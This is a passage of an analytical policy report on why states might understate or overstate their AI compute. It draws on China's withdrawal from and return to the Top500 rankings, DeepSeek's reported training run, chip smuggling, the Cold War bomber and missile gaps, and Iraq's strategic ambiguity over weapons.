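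### How Chinese machines left the Top500

The closest real case is the Top500, the supercomputer ranking behind the "6,000 times" headline. It isn't a compute declaration, but participation is voluntary, the results are public, and Chinese institutions have changed their behaviour during a long dispute over export controls.

Chinese supercomputing centres once competed hard for places on the TOP500 list. Tianhe-2 led it from 2013 to 2015, and Sunway TaihuLight led it in 2016 and 2017. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the ranking, recalled in 2023 that a place in the top ten was "a trophy a country had to boast about", according to Flanders-China's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*.

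Sources disagree by up to seven years about when this stopped. Lockwood dates it to 2016, insideHPC to 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* to "around 2021", and a Reuters report in The Standard, *China beats US with worlds fastest supercomputer* (2026), to 2023. They seem to be dating different events. TaihuLight, in 2016, was the last new Chinese machine to take first place before 2026, but Chinese centres kept submitting other machines for years afterwards.

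The earliest report of a deliberate decision to hold back a top machine comes from June 2019. Unnamed sources said that Chinese decision makers had withheld the newest Shuguang supercomputers, which the company Sugon helped develop, so as not to "fan the flames" of the trade dispute, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’*. The sources put the machines above 200 petaflops (0.2 EFLOPS) and more than 50 per cent faster than the best American ones. (Those numbers fit together badly. The American leader, Summit, had scored 148.6 petaflops, and 200 is only about 35 per cent more.)

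In March 2021, two new Chinese machines each passed one exaflop on the Top500's benchmark. They would have been the first on the list to reach that speed, but neither appeared on it that year, The Next Platform reported in November. In 2022, a Chinese scientist involved in the work said that research institutions had "indefinitely halted" their submissions. China still had 173 systems on that year's June list, more than any other country, according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*.

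China's fastest machines appear to have gone missing from the TOP500 list between 2019 and 2021, and new entries of ordinary ones appear to have nearly stopped by about 2023. TechSpot counted only one new Chinese system in the first list of that year. Later counts come from Hsiao's *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions* and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

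| Top500 list | Chinese systems | American systems |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 173 | 126 |
| November 2022 | 162 | 126 |
| June 2023 | 134 | 150 |
| November 2024 | 62 | 172 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

The count falls years after the submissions stop because a machine stays on the list until enough faster ones push it off the bottom. Withholding may not be the only cause, because China may also have had fewer new machines to submit. Hsiao points out that the decline coincided with the American blacklisting of Inspur, a major Chinese supercomputer manufacturer, in March 2023.

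### Why they left

insideHPC calls fear of further sanctions the "consensus theory", but the evidence for it is thinner than the phrase suggests. We can be fairly sure that the missing machines existed, because scientists published papers about work they had done on them. It is less certain that anyone ordered the laboratories to keep quiet. Chinese colleagues told Dongarra that they didn't have permission to submit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. The geographer Zhou Yu, on the other hand, told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that it was unclear whether there was a top-down command, since some universities were still sending data.

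The motive is mostly inferred. The unnamed scientist of 2022 blamed "trade frictions" with the United States, which could mean fear of sanctions or just resentment. In 2023 Dongarra suggested that a Chinese machine in first place might provoke the United States into restricting more technology. Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* presented this as speculation, and Dongarra's explanation began with "Maybe". The following year, in Asia Financial's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Dongarra says without qualification that the results are missing because Beijing fears tougher American action. His opinion deserves weight because he knows the people involved, but no Chinese official has confirmed it.

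The Next Platform gathered other explanations in 2021 from laboratory leaders in the United States, Japan and Europe. Several people suspected that China didn't want to take first place only to lose it within months to Frontier, an American machine they expected to be faster. Another suggestion was that China could make the ranking worthless by leaving it. The fear of losing first place quickly could explain a delay of one or two editions of the ranking, but it can't easily explain why the machines were still missing years later.

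Lin offered the bluntest version of the sanctions theory in Hamburg, with a slide that matched Chinese entries on the Top500 to Chinese institutions on the Entity List. Lockwood took this to mean that the United States had turned the ranking into a hit list. The match is real, but it doesn't show that the ranking caused the blacklisting. The centres with the fastest machines are also likely to do military work, so they could end up on both lists anyway. The American notices cite military uses and never mention a Top500 place. However, the 2019 notice justifies Sugon's listing partly because the company had "publicly acknowledged" military users of its computers. That is direct evidence that disclosure can hurt a company, although Sugon had disclosed who used its machines, not how fast they were.

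The Chinese scientists hid very little from specialists. They described the 2021 machines in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, a prestigious supercomputing award, and American officials could read those papers. But China avoided a ranking that newspapers all over the world would report. If the motive was fear of sanctions, the authorities were presumably more worried about politicians than intelligence analysts. A government with the same worry about AI compute might let its engineers publish many technical details but refuse to give a national total.

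Absence from the list proves little by itself, since most of the giant American AI systems are also missing and their owners have no American sanctions to fear. The Chinese absences are more suggestive because the same institutions were previously keen to take part.

### LineShine's return

LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 list in first place in June 2026. It scored 2.198 exaflops, about 21 per cent more than the American machine El Capitan, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It uses only CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary computers, but its CPUs have extra circuits for the matrix arithmetic that AI needs. Addison Snell, an industry analyst, told Reuters that China's wish for recognition was a surprise, though the machine's speed was not.

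LineShine's entry increased China's listed computing power, but the hardware already existed. In April, the Chinese machines on the list totaled about 0.31 EFLOPS. LineShine had been running since late 2025, by Lockwood's account, but nobody had submitted it. Adding it brings the total to about 2.5 EFLOPS, which cuts the ratio in the "6,000 times" headline to about 750.

The LineShine entry reveals almost nothing about China's AI compute. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) puts the system's theoretical FP16 peak at 11 EFLOPS. That is about 11,000 H100e, or 0.6 per cent of China's declared national total and 1 per cent of Colossus 2. On the Top500's mixed-precision test, which is closer to AI work, LineShine came fourth with less than half of El Capitan's score. A government could therefore approve this disclosure and still want to keep its AI chips secret.

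LineShine's location fits the idea that states hide compute that sanctions can still reach and display the rest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) blacklisted the Shenzhen centre in April 2021, and listed Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, the name of LineShine's builder, as one of its aliases. Work on the hardware began in 2023, two years after the centre had lost easy access to American technology, so publishing couldn't cause that loss.

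The gaps in the disclosure fit a wish to avoid export controls even better. Dongarra's report gives the number of cores, the network layout and the memory size, but the processor's manufacturer and production process "are not stated". Those details would help Washington decide which factory or machine tool to restrict next. Lockwood noticed that one paper on LineShine specifies a different Chinese supercomputer's memory down to its speed grade, but in the next paragraph describes LineShine's only as "DDR memory", an omission that seems deliberate.

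The older machines are a problem for the theory, because the two that passed an exaflop in 2021 also used Chinese processor designs, yet China kept them off the list. The theory may still partly hold, since a Chinese design may need a foreign factory. The Next Platform thought manufacturing was China's main weakness at the time, and in April 2021 the United States blacklisted several of the chip designers. But after that there was much less to protect, and the machines still didn't appear. In November 2026, LineShine was still first and no other big Chinese system had joined it on the list, according to TOP500 (2026).

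LineShine may still be vulnerable to export controls. Its processors use an instruction set that the British company Arm licenses, and part of their manufacture may depend on foreign factories. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, responded to the ranking by calling for stronger controls on the export and manufacture of CPUs for China, World Trade Scanner reported. If the designers thought the ranking could not lead to further restrictions, his response suggests they may have been wrong.

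The return may also have a simpler explanation. Dongarra heard in China that the machine had no government funding, so its designers felt free to submit it. This may be true, but the chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs the national supercomputing centres in both Shenzhen and Guangzhou, according to Shenzhen Government Online (2026), which casts some doubt on it. Lockwood could find no account of who else had paid for the machine.

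Lockwood also heard that the designers had to fight Chinese officials for permission to submit the result. If so, the entry happened because scientists who wanted credit for their work prevailed over officials, and it shouldn't be read as a national strategy. The Next Platform's 2021 story is consistent with this. The publication got its first hint of the hidden machines from a contact at a Chinese facility who was unhappy that the engineers would get no international recognition.

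Goodrich, by contrast, saw a message from the Chinese state. He told Reuters that China hoped to convince the world that export controls were useless and that people would "ignore the details". State media welcomed the result, as in People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026), but that doesn't show that the government planned the publicity.

Another entry that displays Chinese hardware modestly supports the theory. China Telecom's new system on the November 2026 list combines processors from Hygon, which the United States blacklisted in 2019, with accelerators from MetaX, according to a Russian trade report, ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). On balance, the theory explains what LineShine's designers left out better than why they entered. Under a policy of showing off everything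 beyond the reach of sanctions, the older machines should have appeared on the list as well.

### DeepSeek's training run and its chips

The best-known dispute over disclosed AI compute involves a company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In December 2024, it released a model called V3 and reported that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. DeepSeek put the cost at about $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments.

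The figure passes a rough check. Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter (the internal numbers that the model uses for any one piece of text) for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, which outsiders can confirm because DeepSeek released the model. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

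Given the number of tokens DeepSeek reported, its declared 2.788 million chip-hours work out to about 330 trillion operations per second for each H800, or a third of the chip's peak at FP16. That is a normal rate for a large training run, but it doesn't prove the declared total is complete or accurate, because outsiders can't check the number of tokens and DeepSeek could have left out failed runs.

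ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same run as an anchor for estimating how much training Chinese labs do, but multiplies it by 1.5 for likely under-reporting. The analyst argues that Chinese labs gain from low figures, which make them look efficient and make their need for chips look smaller while export controls are under scrutiny. That is a sensible reason to expect some bias, but it can't tell us the size. The analyst doesn't derive the 1.5 from a leak or an audit. If it were right for V3, each chip would have averaged about 22 per cent of its FP16 peak, which is low but quite possible. (The choice matters less than it might seem. Even if the 1.5 applied to all the training in the estimate, removing it would lower ChinaTalk's total for China by only about 8 per cent.)

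In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of the American data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because of export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought they were a mixture that included H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had designed for legal sale in China. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's computing complied with the rules. The training figure of 2.788 million chip-hours can't show how many chips DeepSeek owned, because even a fleet of 50,000 could do that much work in about 56 hours.

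DeepSeek's incentives are also different from China's. A company may want to look efficient to attract customers and researchers, or to keep competitors guessing about its methods. If it has bought restricted chips, it needs to protect the sellers. None of these motives depends on the national total. A government may be pleased when a domestic company seems to do a lot with few chips, because this makes export controls look pointless, but it may also want a high national total as a sign of industrial success.

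If a ministry adds up what companies report, and the companies leave out some of their chips, the ministry will under-declare without knowing it. Companies may also have reasons to mislead their own government. According to the Financial Times, Chinese regulators told large technology firms in 2025 to stop buying some Nvidia chips, so having foreign hardware could embarrass a company at home as well as abroad. Even if a company is probably hiding compute, it doesn't follow that its state is.

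### Why smuggled chips are awkward to declare

Smuggled chips are awkward for a state even if no one at home has broken the law. Lawyers told the Financial Times in 2025 that it was legal to receive and resell restricted Nvidia chips inside China as long as the importer had paid the duties. The people at risk are mostly abroad, and include the distributors who sold the chips, the companies that posed as the final customers and the agents who shipped them, who may all have broken American law or the law of a country along the route.

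A detailed declaration would give investigators evidence of how a state obtained chips despite export controls. Suppose a government declares the locations of 30,000 chips of a model that the United States has never licensed for sale to its country. American investigators would know that the chips had arrived and roughly how many to look for. They could compare the dates with unusual orders from distributors in nearby countries, and an inspector who read the serial numbers could trace individual chips to their first buyer. The state would lose its supply route, and other intermediaries would become more reluctant to deal with it.

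The government could instead include the smuggled chips in a single total in EFLOPS, which doesn't reveal who made them. The government that imposed the export controls might still notice that the total was too high for the known supply, but it couldn't tell which chips accounted for the difference. So smuggling gives a state a stronger motive to be vague about the kinds of chips it holds than to understate how much compute they provide. If the declaration had to list every chip model, the state would have a motive to omit the smuggled ones. Judgments about whether China's official total includes smuggled chips, and how many there are, rely on outside estimates.

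### The cost of silence

Withholding its new machines from the June 2019 list didn't protect Sugon. A few days after the list appeared, the United States put the company and four other Chinese organisations on the Entity List. The American government already had enough information from other sources. We can't know whether a Chinese machine in first place would have led to a harsher response.

It also left outsiders to guess, and some of their estimates were high. In 2023 Dongarra thought that China might already be running three exascale machines, more than any other country, and that they might have a higher peak performance than Frontier. By 2024 he believed that China had machines faster than any on the list. He relied on papers and conversations with Chinese colleagues, but had no benchmark results. When LineShine appeared, the Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China,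 not the U.S* (2026) counted only five publicly verified exascale computers in the world, and LineShine was the only Chinese one. Dongarra may have been right about the others, and China could have settled the matter at any time by submitting them to the list.

Overestimates of a state's AI compute could be dangerous. A rival that can't rule out a large hidden stock of chips may expand its own compute as though that stock exists, and in the situation that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, it might even attack. A government in charge of export controls may likewise assume that more chips are leaking than really are, and restrict sales it would otherwise have allowed. If the hidden stock is small, the state that kept quiet about its compute suffers these reactions without having the chips that would justify them. Publishing a low figure might not correct the mistake, because a state with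 a great deal to hide would publish the same figure.

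## Overstating strength to deter rivals: the bomber gap, the missile gap and Iraq

Some states would rather have their rivals overestimate them. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had far fewer weapons that could reach the United States than the United States had aimed at it. Soviet leaders had good reason to hope that Washington wouldn't notice, and for several years it didn't. American intelligence agencies forecast hundreds of Soviet bombers, and then hundreds of missiles, that arrived late or never. People at the time called these supposed Soviet leads the bomber gap and the missile gap. Neither began with a formal declaration, since Moscow never published a total for either weapon and the numbers came from American estimates.

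### The bomber gap

In April 1954, American air attachés in Moscow watched a rehearsal for the May Day air show from a distance and reported between 12 and 20 of a new jet bomber, which the Americans called the Bison. It seemed able to reach the United States. At the Aviation Day display on 13 July 1955, they counted ten Bisons, then nine, then nine more. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it flew. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection that the CIA published with declassified documents, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of these sightings.

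The well-known explanation is that the same aircraft flew past more than once. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official history, says that ten Bisons apparently circled the stand in different formations and were probably all that existed. But the trick may never have happened. Kaplan writes that nobody ever confirmed the story, and although a count of ten, nine and nine would fit ten aircraft making three passes, with one dropping out after the first, it would also fit 28 different aircraft.

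The forecast also relied on estimates of factory output. Every Bison came from the Fili plant in Moscow, and analysts worked out its floor space from German aerial photographs taken during the Second World War. They assumed that the plant ran two shifts and built bombers in batches of ten, that output would rise along the "learning curve" American aircraft companies had observed, and that a second plant would open once the first reached its peak. From this, they forecast about 500 bombers by the early 1960s.

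American targeting studies had separately concluded that the Soviet Union would need about 500 long-range bombers to destroy what analysts thought were its targets. By Kaplan's account, analysts accepted evidence that fitted this supposed Soviet goal and discounted the rest, so the agreement between the two figures was closer to circular reasoning than to the confirmation it appeared to be.

In March 1956, the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a slower turboprop bomber, and would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. In the estimate, which the CIA history reproduces, the drafters wrote that their evidence was incomplete, that they had relied partly on what Soviet leaders would probably think they needed, and that they couldn't be confident of the result. There was a public outcry despite these caveats.

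The first strong evidence against the forecast came from the U-2, a CIA spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. In July 1956, U-2s photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, although the Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had nearly 100. Pedlow and Welzenbach (1998) write in *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* that the photographs settled the controversy and that the White House refused Air Force requests for extra B-52 bombers because of them. But the March estimate had listed about 25 home bases for Soviet long-range bombers, so the photographs couldn't rule out a large fleet elsewhere, and the forecasts stayed high for another year.

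CIA economists found a second kind of evidence in the aircraft's tail numbers. In photographs from around the Fili plant, the numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. If the plant was building in batches of five, it was producing about half as many bombers as the Air Force believed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh the other evidence. They were still deadlocked in the autumn of 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Everyone could then agree that Moscow had decided to build missiles instead of bombers, without giving up the belief that it wanted a huge force.

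| Date of estimate | Soviet heavy bombers forecast |
|---|---|
| March 1956 | 700 by mid-1959 |
| 1957 | 400–600 by 1960, including tankers |
| 1958 | 100–200 by 1960, including tankers |
| Most the Soviet Union ever had | 150, plus about 50 tankers |

The figures for 1957 and 1958 come from a White House comparison, the *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The last row comes from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's military analysis. The error was even larger for the tankers that would have refuelled medium bombers in flight. In 1954 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 850 by 1959, but it never acquired more than about 70.

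### The missile gap

The missile gap grew out of a real achievement. In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October the same type of rocket put Sputnik into orbit. In November the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts that President Eisenhower had set up to study civil defence, warned him that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended a large increase in military spending and a national programme of fallout shelters.

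The same month, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. Kaplan found no solid evidence behind this number. Air Force intelligence had in effect reused it from the earlier forecast of 500 bombers. Another estimate in December allowed for as many as 500 ICBMs by mid-1961.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears. On 5 February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", but he didn't say how many. Soviet writers were usually even vaguer, according to a CIA (1959) report on Soviet propaganda. They gave textbook facts about ICBMs in general and left readers to apply them to the Soviet missile. The CIA noted one exception, a May 1958 article in a military journal, which claimed that the missile tested in 1957 had a range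 of over 8,000 kilometres and could land within 10 to 20 kilometres of its target.

The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It was enormous, it needed elaborate launch facilities, and its fuel had to stay so cold that crews couldn't keep the missile fuelled for long. Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better model. American analysts didn't know this, and they could see that SS-6 tests were continuing.

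The tests were also the best clue that the forecast was wrong. By the summer of 1958, American radar had detected only six ICBM launches. An expert panel expected 30 to 40 in total by July 1959, but when it met that August there had been 25. The panel concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace. The agencies therefore lowered their estimate in February 1960, though the Air Force disagreed with the figures for later years.

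| Middle of year | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Launchers in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

These figures come from a declassified CIA study by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird include in their collection. The last column is an American reconstruction based on later analysis of the whole Soviet programme. The CIA and Air Force forecasts for 1960 and 1961 barely differed, although accounts of the missile gap focus mostly on the quarrel between the two. Both forecasts were about nine times too high for 1960 and at least 35 times too high for 1961.

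The forecast was hard to disprove because that meant showing that missiles were absent from an enormous country. U-2 spy planes had covered only part of it, and their flights ended after the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. In August the first successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The satellite's photographs were blurrier, but later satellites could examine one suspected site after another. In May 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax.

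On 21 September 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. This estimate ended the belief in a missile gap, but even its lower figure was more than twice the true number.

### Who inflated the numbers

Moscow contributed secrecy, some misleading hints, perhaps the circling bombers, and at least one false statement, Khrushchev's claim that missiles were in mass production. The claim had some effect, because a CIA paper of June 1959 accepted it as fact. But the claim came 15 months after the forecast of 500 missiles, and the forecasts fell over the following year. So this boast, his best known, can't explain the peak of the missile gap, although earlier Soviet statements may have contributed to it.

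Several groups of Americans stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles. The Air Force could use such estimates to justify a larger force of its own, and with it a bigger share of the defence budget. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, even told audiences that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

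Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which built the American Atlas missile. In the summer of 1958, he and Senator Stuart Symington told CIA director Allen Dulles that the agency had missed many Soviet ICBM tests. Lanphier reasoned that a country about to deploy hundreds of missiles must have tested more than six. An investigation found no missing tests and suggested that his sources had counted shorter-range missiles. Lanphier was right that the test count was incompatible with the forecast of hundreds of missiles, but the forecast was wrong, not the count.

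Symington was preparing to run for president. Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy also pressed the administration over the missile gap, and RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the issue influenced the very close 1960 election, which Kennedy won. Most of these critics weren't knowingly spreading a falsehood, because they had heard the Air Force figures and didn't know that other agencies disputed them.

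An estimate can be accurate even when its source has a motive to skew it. The Army and the Navy forecast far fewer missiles than the CIA did, and their figures were the closest to the truth. Few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took those figures seriously, partly because the Army and the Navy competed with the Air Force for money and so gained from low estimates.

Honest estimators can also produce biased estimates. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he thought the Air Force had misread scanty data and hadn't meant to deceive anyone. Garthoff attributes much of the error to a preference for the worst case. Analysts believed that an underestimate might lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money.

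This preference alone can push a forecast far upwards. Suppose an analyst thinks each missile left out of the estimate does ten times as much harm as each one wrongly included. To minimise the expected harm, the analyst would choose an estimate with a 10 in 11 chance of being too high. The analyst hasn't lied, but a reader who takes the number for a best guess will be badly misled.

American secrecy made the errors harder to correct. When the CIA lowered its Bison figures in November 1956, it couldn't tell Congress about the U-2. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, some members suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money, or that the White House had lowered the new ones to save money. Eisenhower had the same problem during the missile gap, when he couldn't explain in public why he was so calm.

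### What the bluff bought

Khrushchev had an incentive to overstate his missile strength, because he hoped to use foreign fear of it in diplomacy. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, a RAND study by Horelick and Rush (1965), examines how Soviet leaders tried to exploit weapons politically and how far their threats exceeded their capabilities.

The main test was Berlin. In November 1958, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept new terms for the city, and that winter he made some of his strongest claims about missiles. The Western allies stayed united, and the deadline passed without the treaty he wanted. He renewed the pressure in 1961, but the September estimate reached Washington during that crisis. In October, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones.

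Any protection the Soviet Union gained by exaggerating its strength is harder to measure. With four launchers and a small bomber fleet, it was vulnerable to an American first strike, and the exaggeration may have made such a strike look more dangerous than it was. But there is little sign that Eisenhower wanted to launch one. Sputnik also brought the Soviet Union a great deal of prestige, though that came from a real achievement.

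We have to weigh these doubtful gains against the American build-up. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union had only 209 operational ICBM launchers between 1963 and 1965, and needed the rest of the decade to catch up.

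It isn't clear how much of this build-up was due to the bluff. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara conceded that the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. His explanation, as Weapons and Warfare summarises it, was that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, and Washington couldn't be sure that it wouldn't. That worry about industrial capacity would have existed without Khrushchev's boasts. The Kennedy administration also kept expanding the force after September 1961, when it knew that the gap was false. The boasts probably increased support for the build-up and made it start sooner. Even if that was their only effect, they seem to have done Khrushchev more harm than good, because they helped a richer rival justify spending that the Soviet Union couldn't afford.

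### Iraq's two audiences

The Soviet Union wanted all its rivals to think it was strong. Saddam Hussein's Iraq needed one audience to think it was unarmed but, on the usual account, wanted another to suspect it was armed.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its long-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. Economic sanctions would continue until it did so. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed much of its stock without inspectors present, and it didn't keep good enough records to prove this later. In December 2002, it gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages in which it denied having any banned weapons. The denial was true on the main point. The United States and its allies invaded three months later.

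Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, reported in 2004 that the country had no significant stockpiles. He concluded that Saddam had wanted to end the sanctions while keeping Iran unsure whether Iraq still had such weapons, a policy that one of Saddam's generals called "deterrence by doubt". Saddam believed that chemical weapons had helped Iraq survive its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out.

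This policy could work for years and then fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Iran would attack if it thought there was less than a 30 per cent chance that Iraq had chemical weapons, and the United States would attack if it thought the chance was more than 50 per cent. Iraq is safe if both believe that the chance is, say, 40 per cent. Now suppose that the terrorist attacks of September 2001 lower the American threshold to 20 per cent. No shared estimate would then keep Iraq safe, because proving that it had no weapons would invite an Iranian attack, and leaving enough doubt to deter Iran would provoke an American one. Iraq couldn't easily give the two governments different impressions either, because the inspectors reported to the Security Council and Iran could read what they found.

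*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, models a small power that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. A big power must decide what to do without knowing whether the small power is armed. Baliga and Sjöström found that ambiguity can substitute for weapons, because a state that benefits from being suspected of having them has less reason to acquire them.

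A much simpler case than theirs shows why. It has ten states, three of them armed, and one enemy that attacks any state it thinks is less than 30 per cent likely to have weapons. If all ten refuse inspections, the enemy puts the chance at 30 per cent for each and attacks none, so the seven unarmed states are safe without having to arm. If inspections become compulsory, those seven are exposed, and each has to arm itself or risk an attack. Compulsory inspections would therefore give the enemy better information and lead more states to arm. The argument depends on an enemy that weapons would deter. Ambiguity is dangerous against an enemy that attacks because it suspects weapons, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

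Scholars disagree about whether Saddam followed such a policy. The main evidence for it is what he and his officials said after they had lost, when they may have preferred to describe a clever strategy rather than a muddle. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi records to argue that Iraq's conduct was closer to a muddle. In her account, the regime had trouble controlling its own officials and feared that admitting old violations would bring more punishment instead of an end to the sanctions. Coe and Vaynman's explanation, that inspections could have exposed the regime to attack, doesn't require a bluff either. And by the end of 2002 Saddam had let the inspectors back in and told his officials to cooperate, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to preserve doubt whatever the consequences.

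In all these explanations, Iraq couldn't prove after a decade of evasion that it had no weapons of mass destruction. A state that had lied about its AI compute would find it just as hard to prove that it had no hidden chips.

### Would a large compute total deter anyone?

A large declared total deters a rival only if the rival believes that the compute exists and that it could be used to cause harm in a war. Khrushchev only had to worry about the first condition, since the purpose of an ICBM was obvious. Compute is dual-use, and the same chips can help design weapons, find flaws in an enemy's software, or recommend films. Even when a state gives its armed forces a large share, the military benefit depends on its models, data and weapons, and on whether its officers use the results well. A rival can therefore learn very little about how a war would go from a declared total of, say, 2 million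 H100e.

The Cold War cases suggest that exaggerating a lead to discourage a rival could make it race harder. When Americans believed that they were falling behind, they demanded more bombers and missiles. A poorer rival might decide that it can't win and stop trying, but the United States and China can both afford to respond to a false lead by building more. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about sabotage, an exaggerated total could also bring a state closer to the point at which a rival would attack its data centres.

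A demonstration would probably convince a rival more than a declared count of hardware. Sputnik alarmed Americans because they could see it pass overhead, and it proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket. Similarly, a government can release an AI model or show what one can do, and the rival can test the result without having to believe any hardware figure. But one excellent model doesn't show how much compute the country has left, just as one working rocket didn't show how many more the Soviet Union was producing.

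Compute is also easier to trace than missiles were. The Soviet Union built its own ICBMs, so there were no foreign suppliers' sales records to check. A state that claimed an extra million Nvidia chips would have to explain why they didn't show up in Nvidia's sales, in trade data or in its own electricity use. A careful bluffer would therefore claim extra domestic chips, since outsiders know less about their production, as the disputed estimates of Huawei's output show.

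Fast growth also shortens the time a bluff has to last. If a country's compute grows by 46 per cent a year, the rate projected for China, a claim that is 50 per cent too high becomes true in about 13 months. Khrushchev had to keep up his bluff for years while his engineers worked on a better missile. A government today might tell itself that it was only announcing next year's total early, even though its rivals' growth would make that total unimpressive by the time it was true.

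Deterrence looks like a weak reason to over-declare AI compute. It is a stronger reason when a government can tie the compute to a specific military use, but in those cases the government would usually want to keep the details secret.

### Observers with something to gain

Even if no government bluffs, analysts can mistakenly infer a compute gap, as they did with the bomber gap. They now estimate the number of chips in a data centre from its size and power supply, much as their predecessors estimated the number of Soviet bombers from the floor space of the Fili factory. But the data centre may be half empty or waiting for a grid connection. Forecasts can add to the error. After five years, a country's compute would be 6.6 times as large if it grew by 46 per cent a year, and 19 times as large if it grew by 80 per cent. An analyst who prefers the worst case can therefore, without finding any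 more chips, nearly triple the forecast by choosing the higher rate.

As in the 1950s, some of the people who comment on these numbers have a stake in them. In October 2025, OpenAI warned the White House of an "electron gap", because China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. OpenAI wanted the government to help the country build power plants much faster, which would benefit its own data centres. The figures show a real difference in electricity supply, but they don't measure AI compute, since most of the new capacity serves factories, homes and other users. A reader who took the electron gap for a compute gap would repeat the 1950s mistake of overestimating a rival.

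The debate over export controls gives people reasons to overstate or understate China's chip supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the American controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese competitors. A high estimate of China's own chip production supports that case, and Nvidia would gain from selling more chips there. Officials who want credit for the controls benefit from a low estimate. These interests tend to reverse for estimates of smuggling. A high estimate helps those who want stricter enforcement, while a company whose chips are smuggled would prefer a low one.

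The record of the Army and the Navy is a reason not to dismiss any of these people because of who pays them. A more useful test is whether an estimate rests on evidence that would have looked different if the estimate were wrong. The tail numbers on the Bisons passed this test, since a plant that built in batches of ten would have produced aircraft with numbers ending in 15 to 19. The figure of 500 missiles failed it, because its supporters could claim that the Soviet Union had hidden every missing launcher.

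## Overstating compute for prestige, investment and promotion

A ministry that adds up its figures honestly can still report too high a national compute total if the people supplying those figures gain from overstating them. Ministries rarely count chips themselves. They ask provinces for a figure, the provinces ask cities, and the cities ask the companies and agencies that run the data centres.

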